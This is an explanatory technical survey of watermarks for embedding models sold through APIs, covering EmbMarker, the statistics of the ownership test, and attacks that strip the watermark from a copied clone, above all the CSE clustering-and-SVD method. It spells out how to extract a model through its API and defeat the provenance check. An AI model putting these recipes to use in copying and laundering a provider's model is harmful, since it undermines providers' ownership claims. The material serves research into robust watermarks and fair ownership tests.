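# Removing watermarks from embedding models copied through an API: the attacks and how ownership tests respond

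## How an embedding model is copied and how a watermark is planted in it

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. An embedding model, a neural network trained on large amounts of writing, computes this list for a sentence, paragraph or whole document, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Search engines, recommendation systems and spam filters use embeddings because a program can compare lists of numbers far more easily than sentences. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Cohere, sell embeddings over the internet. A customer's program sends a text to the company's application programming interface (API) and gets an embedding back. This business is usually called Embeddings-as-a-Service (EaaS).

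The provider keeps its model secret, but each embedding it sells reveals a little of what the model does. A customer who collects enough embeddings can train a second model to imitate the first, and can then sell embeddings too. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to plant a hidden signal, called a watermark, in the embeddings so that a copied model carries it and the provider can later detect it. Researchers have also worked out how to remove the watermark, sometimes in the same paper. How far anyone can trust a provider's ownership test depends a good deal on how well the watermark survives a copier's attempts to remove it.

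### Copying a model through its API

An embedding of 1,536 numbers is a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Real embeddings use only part of this range. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found an average cosine of 0.83 between the embeddings of ordinary texts and that of one chosen reference text. Texts with little in common can therefore still have a high cosine, and a watermark has to be detectable despite this.

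Copying a model by training on its answers is called model extraction, or an imitation attack. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, breaks it into three steps: the copier sends a collection of texts to the API, stores the embedding returned for each, and trains a new model, the clone, on the pairs. The provider's embeddings serve as the training targets, so the copier needs no human labels. The copier also doesn't need to know the provider's architecture or training data.

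The training itself is ordinary. For a text x the clone computes a vector g(x), and the error is the squared distance between g(x) and the embedding e(x) that the provider returned. Averaged over all the texts, this is the mean squared error:

loss = average over x of ‖g(x) − e(x)‖²

Training adjusts the clone's weights until the loss is small. When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 − 2cos(g(x), e(x)), so a small loss means the clone's vectors point in almost the same direction as the provider's.

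The API's answers cost very little. Most of these experiments copy OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002*, which OpenAI lists at $0.10 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to Shetty, the four text collections that researchers use for copying total about 10 million tokens, so embedding them all costs about $1. A clone good enough to compete in a real market would need much more varied text, but even a billion tokens would cost only $100 at the same price.

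Someone who copies a model through an API receives only its embeddings, so the watermark has to be in the embeddings. Most of the older watermarks for neural networks therefore fail here. Some write a pattern into the model's weights, which the owner can check only by seeing the suspect's weights, and a rival who sells access through an API has no reason to show them. Seeing them would not help much anyway, because the clone is trained afresh, often on a different architecture, and the API's outputs don't carry the pattern. Other schemes train a classifier to give prearranged wrong labels for secret inputs, but an embedding service returns no labels. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) rules out watermarks that swap words for synonyms in generated text for a similar reason.

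A provider can seldom tell a copier's queries from those of other customers, so it has to give every customer watermarked embeddings. The watermark must therefore also be weak enough to keep the embeddings useful.

### The EmbMarker watermark

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first watermark for this situation, EmbMarker. It is a backdoor watermark, a planted change that appears only under secret conditions. An attacker normally plants a backdoor in a victim's model, but here the provider puts it into its own answers and relies on the copier to train it into the clone.

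The provider prepares two secrets, a trigger set T and a target embedding e_t. The trigger set holds 20 words drawn at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1% in a general body of text. Peng and colleagues measured these frequencies in WikiText, a collection of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. The target embedding is a fixed vector of length 1.

When a text arrives, the provider computes its original embedding e_o and counts how many different trigger words occur in S, the set of words in the text. The count fixes a weight Q:

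Q(S) = min(|S ∩ T|, m) / m

Peng and colleagues set m, the number of triggers that brings the watermark to full strength, to 4. A text without trigger words gets Q = 0, a text with one gets 0.25, and a text with four or more gets 1. A trigger word that occurs twice counts once. The provider then mixes the two vectors and returns

e_p = [(1 − Q) e_o + Q e_t] / ‖(1 − Q) e_o + Q e_t‖

The top of the fraction moves the embedding along the straight line from e_o towards e_t. The bottom normalises the result, stretching it back to length 1. Without this step the change would be easy to spot, because averaging two length-1 embeddings that point in different directions gives a shorter one. The customer gets the original embedding at Q = 0 and, whatever the text was about, the target embedding at Q = 1.

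Suppose a text contains one trigger word and its original embedding e_o has a cosine of 0.70 to the target e_t. The mixture is 0.75 e_o + 0.25 e_t. Its dot product with e_t is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.775. Its squared length is 0.75² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.8875, so its length is about 0.942 and its cosine to the target is 0.775 / 0.942, or about 0.82. With two triggers the cosine is 0.92, with three 0.98 and with four exactly 1. The customer with the one-trigger text loses little, since the returned embedding still has a cosine of 0.98 to the original. The watermark adds less signal when ordinary embeddings already lie closer to the target. If the text starts at 0.83, the average that Wang and colleagues measured, one trigger raises the cosine only to 0.90.

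The clone learns the watermark because its training loss penalises any difference between g(x) and the returned embedding, so it has to reproduce the shift towards e_t as well. Texts whose embeddings are shifted have trigger words in common, and the shift is towards the same e_t whether the text is a film review or a spam subject line.

The clone also generalises from the watermark. In the texts that Peng and colleagues used for copying, most watermarked samples held a single trigger word, and samples with four were very rare or absent. Yet the clone's embeddings were closest to the target for texts made up of four trigger words. The effects of single words seem to add up inside the clone. This lets the provider keep the disturbance small for customers and still get a strong signal when testing a suspect model, by comparing its embeddings of texts made up of trigger words with its embeddings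 of ordinary texts.

Using trigger words of moderate frequency is a compromise. If the words are too rare, hardly any text in the copier's collection contains one, and the clone gets too few watermarked samples to learn from. Peng and colleagues showed this with RedAlarm, an earlier backdoor method triggered by one rare token. Clones trained on its output showed no reliable trace of the target on any of four datasets. If the words are too common, the provider alters a large share of the embeddings it sells. Accuracy in later uses then drops, and a copier who plots the embeddings can start to see the altered ones separate from the rest.

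The other two settings, the size of the trigger set and m, involve a similar trade-off. A small trigger set leaves few watermarked samples, while a large one makes them conspicuous. With m = 1, a single trigger word replaces the whole embedding with the target. About 1% of all answers then become identical, which lowers accuracy and is easy to notice. With a large m, the embeddings of most watermarked texts contain too little of the target for the clone to learn the watermark.

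The watermark's strength also depends on text length, because longer texts are more likely to contain a trigger word. Shetty uses a simplified model in which each word is a trigger with probability 0.005, so a text of k words contains at least one trigger with probability 1 − 0.995^k. That is 22% for 50 words and about 5% for ten. A clone trained on paragraphs therefore gets a stronger watermark than one trained on headlines, and the provider cannot control which the copier sends. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the best trigger set depends on the copier's texts, which the provider does not know when it picks the words.

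### The experimental setup that most papers share

Nearly all the later work reuses Peng and colleagues' setup. The victim is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (some papers call it text-embedding-002), which accepts up to 8,192 tokens and, according to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model*, returns embeddings of 1,536 numbers. The researchers buy unwatermarked embeddings from OpenAI, add the watermark themselves, and then act as the copier, so the experiments don't involve a live watermark.

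The clone is BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, with a small two-layer network on top that converts its output to 1,536 numbers. The usual version has 108 million parameters. Peng and colleagues also tried versions with 29 million and 333 million, and detected the watermark in all three.

The copier's texts come from four public datasets, each of which also supplies a classification task for measuring utility. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, to be classified as positive or negative. MIND and AG News contain news to be classified by topic. Enron Spam contains emails from the energy company Enron, to be classified as spam or legitimate; Shetty uses only their subject lines. Peng and colleagues reported the accuracies below for a small classifier trained on clean and on watermarked embeddings.

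| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Training / test texts | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, EmbMarker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | film review sentences | 2 | 67,349 / 872 | 93.76% | 93.55% |
| MIND | news titles | 18 | 97,791 / 32,592 | 77.30% | 77.29% |
| AG News | news descriptions | 4 | 120,000 / 7,600 | 93.74% | 93.66% |
| Enron Spam | emails | 2 | 31,716 / 2,000 | 94.74% | 94.78% |

The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so by this measure the watermark barely reduces the quality of the embeddings. But the measure is coarse, because a classifier that only has to tell good reviews from bad can stay accurate despite changes that would reorder search results. These accuracies are also for the embeddings that the provider sells, and are little evidence of how good the clone is.

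The common setup makes results comparable across papers, but it is dated. OpenAI now lists ada-002 as an "older embedding model". Its successor text-embedding-3-large, introduced in OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*, returns up to 3,072 numbers. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) still copied ada-002 with BERT on the same four datasets in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*. Wang and colleagues partly departed from this setup by repeating one experiment with two open models as victims, Stella, which returns 1,024 numbers, and NV-Embed-v2, which returns 4,096.

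A more serious limit is that each clone is trained on one narrow dataset. A model trained only on film reviews could not compete with a commercial service, so a copier who wanted to compete would train on many kinds of text. The four datasets provide only limited evidence of how well a watermark would transfer to such a clone.

### Where an attack can act

The copier in these studies suspects a watermark and may well know the published method, but does not know the trigger words or the target embedding. The copier can interfere with the watermark at four points between the first query and the finished service, and can use more than one of them.

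A copier can first weaken the watermark in the query text, because rewording each text before sending it removes some of the trigger words. Shetty's paraphrasing attack also averages the embeddings returned for several rewordings of each text.

An attacker can also tamper with the collected embeddings before training the clone on them. The CSE attack (Clustering, Selection, Elimination) of Shetty and colleagues looks for suspicious samples, estimates the direction they share and subtracts it. Fei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile*, identify the watermarked samples by testing how embeddings react to small changes in meaning. If either attack works, the clone never learns the watermark.

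An attacker can also try to remove the watermark through the clone's training. Wang and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero while the clone learns, and further fine-tuning of a clone that has already inherited the watermark. The attacker hopes that this weakens the watermark faster than it damages the embeddings' ability to represent meaning.

Last, the copier can leave the watermark in the clone and change the embeddings it returns. Peng and colleagues considered a cyclic shift, which moves every coordinate one place along. Chen and colleagues also cut the vectors down to their first 1,024 coordinates, and *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) deals with the three operations in its title. A shift or a rotation preserves every angle between the clone's own embeddings, so a customer's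 search works exactly as before. But it changes the direction of the watermarked embeddings, so comparing them with the provider's stored target embedding no longer reveals the watermark.

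## How the ownership test works and what counts as removal

All these attacks aim to get a clone past the provider's ownership test. The provider runs the test when it suspects that a rival service is a copy. To do so, it only needs to send texts to the rival's API and receive embeddings, as any paying customer can. Peng and colleagues published the test together with EmbMarker, and most later papers use it with small changes.

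### The test texts and the cosine gap

The provider first writes two sets of short texts. A trigger text is a string of m words from the trigger set, and an ordinary text is a string of m words from outside it. EmbMarker sets m to 4, so a trigger text is four trigger words in a row, with no grammar connecting them. Twenty trigger words give 4,845 combinations of four, so the provider won't run out of test texts.

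A copier who expects a test could watch for test strings that look nothing like normal queries and answer them differently. *From Essence to Defense* (2025), which proposes a watermark triggered by a text's meaning, avoids this problem by using test queries that resemble ordinary use of the API.

The suspect service returns an embedding for each text, and the provider computes its cosine similarity to the secret target embedding e_t. This gives two sets of numbers, C_b for the trigger texts and C_n for the ordinary ones. The cosine gap is the difference between their averages:

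Δcos = mean of C_b − mean of C_n

Papers usually give it in per cent. A Δcos of 4% means that the trigger texts' cosines are on average 0.04 higher.

In EmbMarker, the provider's own embedding of a trigger text has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 0.83 for ordinary texts, which would give the gap a rough upper limit of about 17%. A clone's gap will normally be smaller because the clone learns the watermark imperfectly.

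Peng and colleagues also report a second number, Δl2, which is the same difference computed from squared distances. They first bring all the vectors to length 1, so each squared distance is 2 − 2cos, and the constant cancels in the subtraction:

Δl2 = (2 − 2 · mean of C_b) − (2 − 2 · mean of C_n) = −2Δcos

So Δl2 adds no information. On SST2, for example, Δcos was 4.07% and Δl2 was −8.13%, which is twice as large with the opposite sign, apart from rounding. Nearly every later paper reports both, but they are not separate pieces of evidence. The relation is still useful for spotting misprints. For one clone trained with dropout, Peng and colleagues report a Δcos of 0.87% and a Δl2 of −2.59%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

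### The KS test

Δcos is a difference between averages, so a few unusual texts can be enough to produce it. The provider also uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to check whether the two sets of cosines differ as a whole. This test doesn't assume that the samples follow any particular distribution.

For any value c, let F_b(c) be the share of trigger texts with a cosine of at most c, and F_n(c) the same share for ordinary texts. The test looks for the value of c at which the two shares differ most:

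D = largest value of |F_b(c) − F_n(c)|

D is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 3 of 20 trigger texts and 14 of 20 ordinary texts have a cosine of at most 0.85, D is at least 11/20.

The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. In that case every way of ordering the pooled cosines from lowest to highest is equally likely, so finding the p-value is a matter of counting. With 20 texts a side, there are 137,846,528,820 ways to arrange 20 trigger and 20 ordinary texts in order. Only two of them separate the sets completely, one with all trigger texts on top and one with all of them at the bottom. Full separation therefore has a p-value of 2 divided by 137,846,528,820, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. In general, for n texts a side and a largest gap of k/n,

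p = 2 × [C(2n, n−k) − C(2n, n−2k) + C(2n, n−3k) − …] / C(2n, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum stops when the second number would fall below zero. For n = 20 this gives the following values.

| Largest gap D | p-value |
|---|---|
| 4/20 | 0.83 |
| 5/20 | 0.57 |
| 6/20 | 0.34 |
| 7/20 | 0.17 |
| 9/20 | 0.034 |
| 10/20 | 0.012 |
| 11/20 | 0.0040 |
| 12/20 | 0.0011 |
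| 13/20 | 0.00027 |
| 19/20 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20/20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The example with 20 texts is realistic. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues state how many texts they used, but the number can be inferred from their p-values. Shetty and colleagues report 0.83, 0.57 and 0.17 in one experiment, and Wang and colleagues report 0.3356, 0.0123, 0.0040, 5.80 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.45 × 10⁻¹¹. These all match the exact p-values for 20 texts a side, and another sample size would produce a different set. Some tables also contain values outside this set, probably because they average several runs. One value, 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁰, is impossible with 20 texts and looks like a misprint for 1.13 × 10⁻⁸, the p-value for a gap of 18/20.

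With a sample this small, the p-value can't fall below 1.45 × 10⁻¹¹, however strong the watermark is. Wang and colleagues report this same value for a clone with a Δcos of 52% and for one with 72%. These gaps are so wide because an attack had first lowered the cosines of ordinary texts. With only five texts a side, the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, even when the two groups separate fully.

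The test can also miss a weak watermark. If the largest gap is a quarter, p is 0.57 with 20 texts on each side but about 0.004 with 100. A provider who gets an unclear result can send more texts, but an innocent model's cosines also differ slightly between trigger texts and ordinary ones, and with a large enough sample the test will detect that difference too.

A larger Δcos does not always come with a smaller p-value. When Peng and colleagues copied the service with different sizes of BERT on SST2, the standard version had a Δcos of 4.07% and a p-value below 10⁻⁵, while the large version had a smaller Δcos, 3.34%, and a p-value below 10⁻⁷. The p-value depends on how much the two sets overlap, so a modest shift that affects every text can produce a lower p-value than a larger average shift with more scatter.

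### AUC

Some later papers replace the p-value with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Shetty explains that here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trigger text ranks higher than a randomly chosen ordinary text. With 20 texts of each kind, there are 400 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the trigger text has the higher cosine, with ties counting half. Single-run AUCs in these papers come in steps of 0.25%, or one pair in 400, which again suggests 20 texts of each kind.

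*WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) reports that, before any attack, clones of a service with the EmbMarker watermark had AUCs of 93.5% on Enron Spam, 95.0% on SST2, 93.1% on MIND and 100% on AG News. An AUC of 93.5% means the trigger text had the higher cosine in 374 of the 400 pairs.

Unlike the usual KS test, the AUC shows which set of texts lies closer to the target. An AUC below 50% means the trigger texts lie farther from the target than the ordinary ones, the opposite of what a watermark would cause. But like the p-value, the AUC stops changing once the sets are fully separated.

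The AUC here compares texts within one suspect model, so a value of 93.5% does not mean the provider would judge 93.5% of suspect services correctly. To measure accuracy across services, researchers would have to train many clones and independently trained models and see how well the test separates the two groups.

### What EmbMarker and innocent models score

The test's result is meaningful only in comparison with an innocent model. In nearly all these experiments, the innocent model is also a clone of the same OpenAI model, but trained on embeddings without a watermark. This comparison is a good control for the watermark, since nothing else differs. It is less informative about the rival models a provider would meet in practice, which may have different training data, a different architecture and no connection with OpenAI. The test also detects the watermark rather than the copying, so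 a clone made before the provider introduced the watermark would pass as innocent.

Peng and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Shetty and colleagues later repeated the comparison to test their CSE attack, and Wang and colleagues did so to test a new watermark against that attack. The table gives the average Δcos in per cent, with the reported bound on the p-value in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Peng and colleagues | Shetty and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
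|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, innocent | −0.07 (> 0.34) | −0.18 (> 0.47) | −0.53 (> 0.16) |
| SST2, EmbMarker | 4.07 (< 10⁻⁵) | 3.56 (< 10⁻³) | 9.71 (< 10⁻¹¹) |
| MIND, innocent | −0.76 (> 0.08) | −0.69 (> 0.26) | −0.60 (> 0.21) |
| MIND, EmbMarker | 4.64 (< 10⁻⁵) | 4.69 (< 10⁻⁶) | 13.53 (< 10⁻¹¹) |
| AG News, innocent | 0.72 (> 0.03) | 0.56 (> 0.36) | 1.11 (> 0.02) |
| AG News, EmbMarker | 12.85 (< 10⁻⁹) | 12.76 (< 10⁻⁹) | 13.15 (< 10⁻¹¹) |
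| Enron Spam, innocent | −0.21 (> 0.03) | −0.38 (> 0.20) | −0.11 (> 0.57) |
| Enron Spam, EmbMarker | 6.17 (< 10⁻⁶) | 5.93 (< 10⁻⁶) | 9.75 (< 10⁻¹⁰) |

(Strictly, a value below 10⁻¹¹ is impossible with 20 texts a side. The entries presumably stand for the minimum, 1.45 × 10⁻¹¹.)

Without an attack, the test works in all twelve comparisons. The EmbMarker clone has a far larger Δcos and a far smaller p-value than the innocent model. The watermark is strongest on AG News in the first two columns, probably because its texts are more than three times as long as those in MIND, the next longest, and so contain more trigger words. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Enron Spam has the shortest texts and still gives a stronger signal than SST2.

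The first two groups agree closely, while Wang and colleagues found gaps two to three times as large on SST2 and MIND. Their experiments differ in several details, and the paper does not investigate the cause. A Δcos of 5% after an attack could therefore mean that the attack did nothing, judged against the first two columns, or that it removed more than half of the signal, judged against the third. Judging an attack requires comparing its Δcos with that of the unattacked clone in the same paper.

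The rows for innocent models matter more for whether the test can be trusted. On AG News and Enron Spam, Peng and colleagues report the innocent p-value only as above 0.03. With 20 texts in each set, a gap of 9/20 between the shares of the two sets below some cosine value gives a p-value of 0.034. An innocent model may have shown a gap that large without any watermark, and the common 5% rule would then count it as a copy.

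On both MIND and AG News, the innocent Δcos falls consistently on one side of zero. On MIND it was −0.76%, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 over the five runs, and the other two groups also got a negative value. On AG News all three values are positive. Differences in training would not produce such a regular pattern. More likely, the trigger words happen to be slightly closer to the target in meaning, or slightly farther from it, than the ordinary words are. The KS test checks whether the two sets have the same distribution, and it often finds that they differ even for an innocent model.

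### Decision thresholds and false accusations

Peng and colleagues propose claiming infringement when p is below 0.005, the threshold Daniel Benjamin and colleagues recommended for scientific findings in 2018. Wang and colleagues use p below 0.001 as their main criterion and treat Δcos as supporting evidence, because they think it is hard to set a threshold for it. With 20 texts in each set, the first rule requires a gap of at least 11/20 and the second at least 13/20.

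If an innocent model's two sets of cosines had the same distribution, the first rule would wrongly flag about one innocent model in 250, and the second about one in 3,700. The distributions often differ slightly, so the true rates may be higher and can't be determined from the p-value. Testing for several watermarks and keeping the best result raises them further.

Wang and colleagues therefore measured false positives directly, running 100,000 tests on models without a watermark. They derived thresholds for Δcos from the results, such as 0.41% for a false-positive rate of 5% and 1.09% for a rate of one in 100,000. The second threshold is unreliable because 100,000 tests should produce only about one such false positive. It also doesn't hold for every dataset, since the innocent clones for AG News in the same paper had an average Δcos of 1.11%, which already exceeds it. The corresponding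 thresholds for Δl2 run from −1.57% to −4.10%. By the relation Δl2 = −2Δcos, they should run from −0.82% to −2.18%, so the two sets of thresholds cannot come from the same tests.

A small p-value can also occur without evidence for the watermark, because the usual KS test measures the size of the gap but not which set has the higher cosines. Wang and colleagues tried an attack that sets suspiciously common coordinate values to zero. At its strongest setting, it produced a p-value of 0.0040 and a Δcos of −9.99%. This passes the 0.005 threshold, but the trigger texts were farther from the target than the ordinary texts, which is no evidence for the watermark. The provider has to check that Δcos is positive, or use a one-sided version of the test, before accusing anyone.

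The discussion so far assumes an honest provider. *FIT-Print* (2025) uses the term "false claim attack" for cases where a developer registers fraudulent test samples to claim someone else's independently trained model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that this can work in practice in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). Their dishonest accusers looked for adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) that also misled models the accusers had never owned. The false claims always succeeded against ownership schemes that follow the common pattern the paper identified, and the targets included Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

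Neither paper deals with text embeddings, but EmbMarker has the same weakness. The outcome of its test depends on the trigger words and the target embedding, and the provider chooses both. A dishonest provider could send thousands of words to a rival's model, pick any direction as the target, and then declare the 20 words with the closest embeddings to be its triggers. The test would wrongly identify the rival's model as a copy, with a very small p-value. *MeMark* (2026) demonstrates the same problem for a watermark in spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses. A claimant who chose the secret key after inspecting an unwatermarked model could make the ownership test accept the claim.

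A provider can guard against this kind of fraud by depositing its secrets with a third party before the rival service exists. It should also be able to prove that it drew the trigger words at random, because some dishonest choices work even on models that nobody has built yet. For example, if the trigger words were all about football and the target came from a text about football, almost any good embedding model would place them close together. This would matter in versions of the test where the target is the suspect service's own embedding of a secret text.

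Random keys also offer a better baseline. *MeMark* reports that none of 30,000 random keys, tested on 20 watermarked models and one clean model, reached the required 51 matches out of 64, which puts the false-positive rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. An embedding provider could run a similar test on the suspect service by drawing many other sets of 20 words from the same frequency band, each with a different target, and counting how often a random set gives a Δcos at least as large as the real one. Unlike the KS test, this comparison does not assume that trigger texts and ordinary texts have the same cosines in an innocent model. It requires many more queries, but these are cheap.

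Chen and colleagues' definition of a verifiable watermark requires both statistical significance and a low risk of false positives. Many earlier papers checked only a handful of models that were not copies per dataset.

### When a watermark counts as removed

Shetty and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a Δcos and a Δl2 close to zero. In *WET*, they call an attack successful if the provider can no longer verify the watermark well and the embeddings still perform well in later uses. Both are sensible, but neither specifies how low the statistics must go, and papers often accept a p-value above the threshold as sufficient.

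Counting a watermark as removed once the p-value rises above 0.005 is too lenient. Suppose an attack reduces the largest gap from 20/20 to 10/20. The p-value rises from 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.012, so the provider can no longer claim a copy under the 0.005 rule. But half of the separation remains. If the provider sends 100 texts of each kind and again finds a gap of one half, the p-value is about 10⁻¹¹. The watermark is still detectable in the clone, but detecting it now takes more than 20 texts of each kind.

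A stricter definition of removal requires the test statistics to return to the range of innocent models. Those models should have gone through the same attack, since the attack can move the statistics. Shetty and colleagues applied their CSE attack to embeddings without a watermark and trained clones on the result. The Δcos of these innocent clones ranged from −2.14% on AG News to 1.09% on MIND, compared with −0.69% to 0.56% without the attack. They reported the p-value on AG News only as above 0.01. A clone with a Δcos of 1% on MIND would therefore look normal among innocent models that had gone through the attack, even though it would look suspicious if compared with one that had not.

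Shetty and colleagues showed what nearly complete removal looks like by giving the attacker the secret target embedding. The attacker subtracted that direction from every embedding before training; a real attacker would have to find the direction first. Δcos fell to between 0.00% and 0.09%, and the p-values were above 0.17 on all four datasets. The result still differs from the innocent baseline, because subtracting the direction brings every text's cosine to the target close to zero, whereas ordinary texts normally have a high cosine to it. Δcos doesn't reflect this difference because the change affects both sets of texts equally. A provider who looked at the average cosines might notice it, but an unusual average is much weaker evidence than a gap tied to secret words.

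The attack must also leave the clone useful, since returning random numbers would remove any watermark. The papers compare classification accuracy before and after the attack, but they have no agreed limit for an acceptable loss. Shetty and colleagues concede in *WET* that simple classification tasks may not be enough to judge embedding quality, and they call for tests on retrieval and text generation. Even if accuracy falls by only a few points, the copier gains nothing from the attack if an embedding model that is free to download is better than the damaged clone.

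Finally, a high p-value is a lack of evidence against the suspect, not proof of innocence. A p-value of 0.57 means that two sets of texts with the same distribution would show a gap at least this large 57% of the time, not that the suspect has a 57% chance of being innocent. A weak watermark may also produce a p-value this high. The innocent controls in these experiments are copies of OpenAI's model, and they pass because their training data had no watermark. Peng and colleagues also report p-values above 0.09 on all four datasets for clones that never picked up the RedAlarm watermark, even though these were copies of a watermarked service and no one had attacked the watermark.

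## Finding the shared watermark direction and subtracting it: the CSE attack

An attacker who knows EmbMarker's target embedding can defeat the ownership test by subtracting that direction from the collected embeddings, with almost no loss of accuracy. A real attacker doesn't know the target embedding and has to find the direction first. The CSE attack finds and removes it in three steps: clustering, selection and elimination. Shetty and colleagues published the attack in August 2024, in the same paper as WARDEN, a watermark meant to resist it.

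### Why the watermark can be found

EmbMarker mixes the same target embedding e_t into every embedding it alters. The embeddings of two texts with trigger words are therefore closer together than they would be based on content alone.

If the original embeddings of two texts have a cosine of 0.70 to each other and to the target, the cosine between their returned embeddings is 0.81 when each text contains one trigger word and 0.74 when only one text does. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against simply going back to a single shared target in newer watermark designs.

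The copier can't see this rise directly, because the API never returns the original embeddings. So CSE uses a second embedding model that has no watermark. Shetty and colleagues used Sentence-BERT (SBERT), which is freely available. Its embeddings differ from the provider's, but they indicate roughly how similar two texts should be.

### Clustering and selection

The attacker first sorts the collected embeddings into groups with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of group centres. Shetty and colleagues used 20 groups. Grouping mostly saves computation, since the next step compares texts in pairs. The 67,349 texts of SST2 form about 2.3 billion pairs, but only about 113 million within 20 equal groups. When Shetty and colleagues plotted the groups, the watermarked samples were spread across them, so clustering doesn't isolate the watermark.

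For each pair within a group, the attacker computes two cosines, D_v from the provider's embeddings and D_s from SBERT's. The attacker ranks all the pairs by each cosine and takes the difference:

D_p = Rank(D_v) − Rank(D_s)

If pairs are ranked from least to most similar, a large positive D_p means that two texts are much closer in the provider's embeddings than in the reference model's. Comparing ranks is more reliable than comparing raw cosines because two models can give different cosines for the same pair and still rank the pairs in a similar order.

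An example in three dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the target is (0, 0, 1) and a group contains four texts with the original embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.96, 0.28, 0). Texts 1 and 2 contain two trigger words each, so the target's weight Q is 0.5 and the API returns (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) for them. It returns the original embeddings for texts 3 and 4. For simplicity, suppose also that the reference model gives the same cosines as the original embeddings.

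| Pair | Reference cosine | Rank | Provider cosine | Rank | D_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.42 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.57 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.94 | 6 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.96 | 6 | 0.68 | 5 | −1 |

The watermarked pair has the largest difference, so the attacker flags texts 1 and 2. But texts 3 and 4 also move up a place, although neither has a watermark. Real models produce many more such false alarms, since SBERT and the provider's model rank many pairs differently for reasons unrelated to the watermark. The flagged set only has to contain a higher proportion of watermarked samples than the rest. In Shetty and colleagues' plots for all four datasets, the flagged embeddings were clearly closer to the target than the others.

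### Elimination

The attacker then looks for what the flagged embeddings have in common, using singular value decomposition (SVD). This standard method finds the direction c_1 along which the flagged embeddings are largest overall, meaning that the sum of the squared dot products (c_1 · e)² is as large as possible. It then finds c_2, the best direction at right angles to c_1, and so on. All these directions have length 1. The attacker subtracts the first K of them, one after another, from every collected embedding e:

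u = e − (c_k · e) c_k

and stretches u back to length 1 each time. (The formula printed in the paper also divides by the length of c_k, which makes no difference when that length is 1.) The clone trains on the result.

In the example, SVD on texts 1 and 2 alone gives c_1 = (0.41, 0.41, 0.82). This direction has a cosine of 0.82 to the target, because two texts are too few to separate the watermark from their content. Now add two more flagged texts with the original embeddings (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), again with two trigger words each. The content of the four texts cancels out, and c_1 becomes exactly (0, 0, 1), the target. Subtracting it from text 1 gives

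(0.71, 0, 0.71) − 0.71 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.71, 0, 0)

which returns to (1, 0, 0), the original embedding, once the attacker restores its length.

The recovery is perfect only because the original embeddings were at right angles to the target. A text with the original embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) would also become (1, 0, 0), making it indistinguishable from text 1. Real embeddings have a large component along the target, which elimination removes along with the watermark.

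### How many directions to remove

In real data, the strongest shared direction is unlikely to be the watermark. Nearly all embeddings from this model point partly the same way, so SVD will tend to find that common direction first. When Wang and colleagues removed just one direction, Δcos for EmbMarker clones rose from 9.71% to 85.20% on SST2 and from 13.15% to 136.32% on AG News. The gap can exceed 100% because some cosines had become negative. With their own watermark, ESpeW, removing one direction cut the average cosine between ordinary texts and the target from 0.83 to 0.06, but cut the average for trigger texts only from 0.94 to 0.72. The attack had removed the similarity that every text has to the target and left much of the watermark in place, so a copier who stops there makes the clone easier to identify than it was before the attack.

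Removing more directions weakens the watermark but also damages the embeddings. Shetty and colleagues tried several values of K. The table gives Δcos in per cent, with the p-value in brackets, and the accuracy of a classifier on the same dataset.

| K | SST2 | Accuracy | MIND | Accuracy | AG News | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 (0.98) | 92.7% | 7.06 (10⁻⁸) | 76.7% | 11.15 (10⁻¹¹) | 94.1% |
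| 10 | 0.68 (0.08) | 91.6% | 7.38 (10⁻¹¹) | 76.4% | 3.06 (6 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 93.7% |
| 25 | 0.63 (0.09) | 90.9% | 1.91 (0.001) | 76.0% | 0.52 (0.004) | 93.3% |
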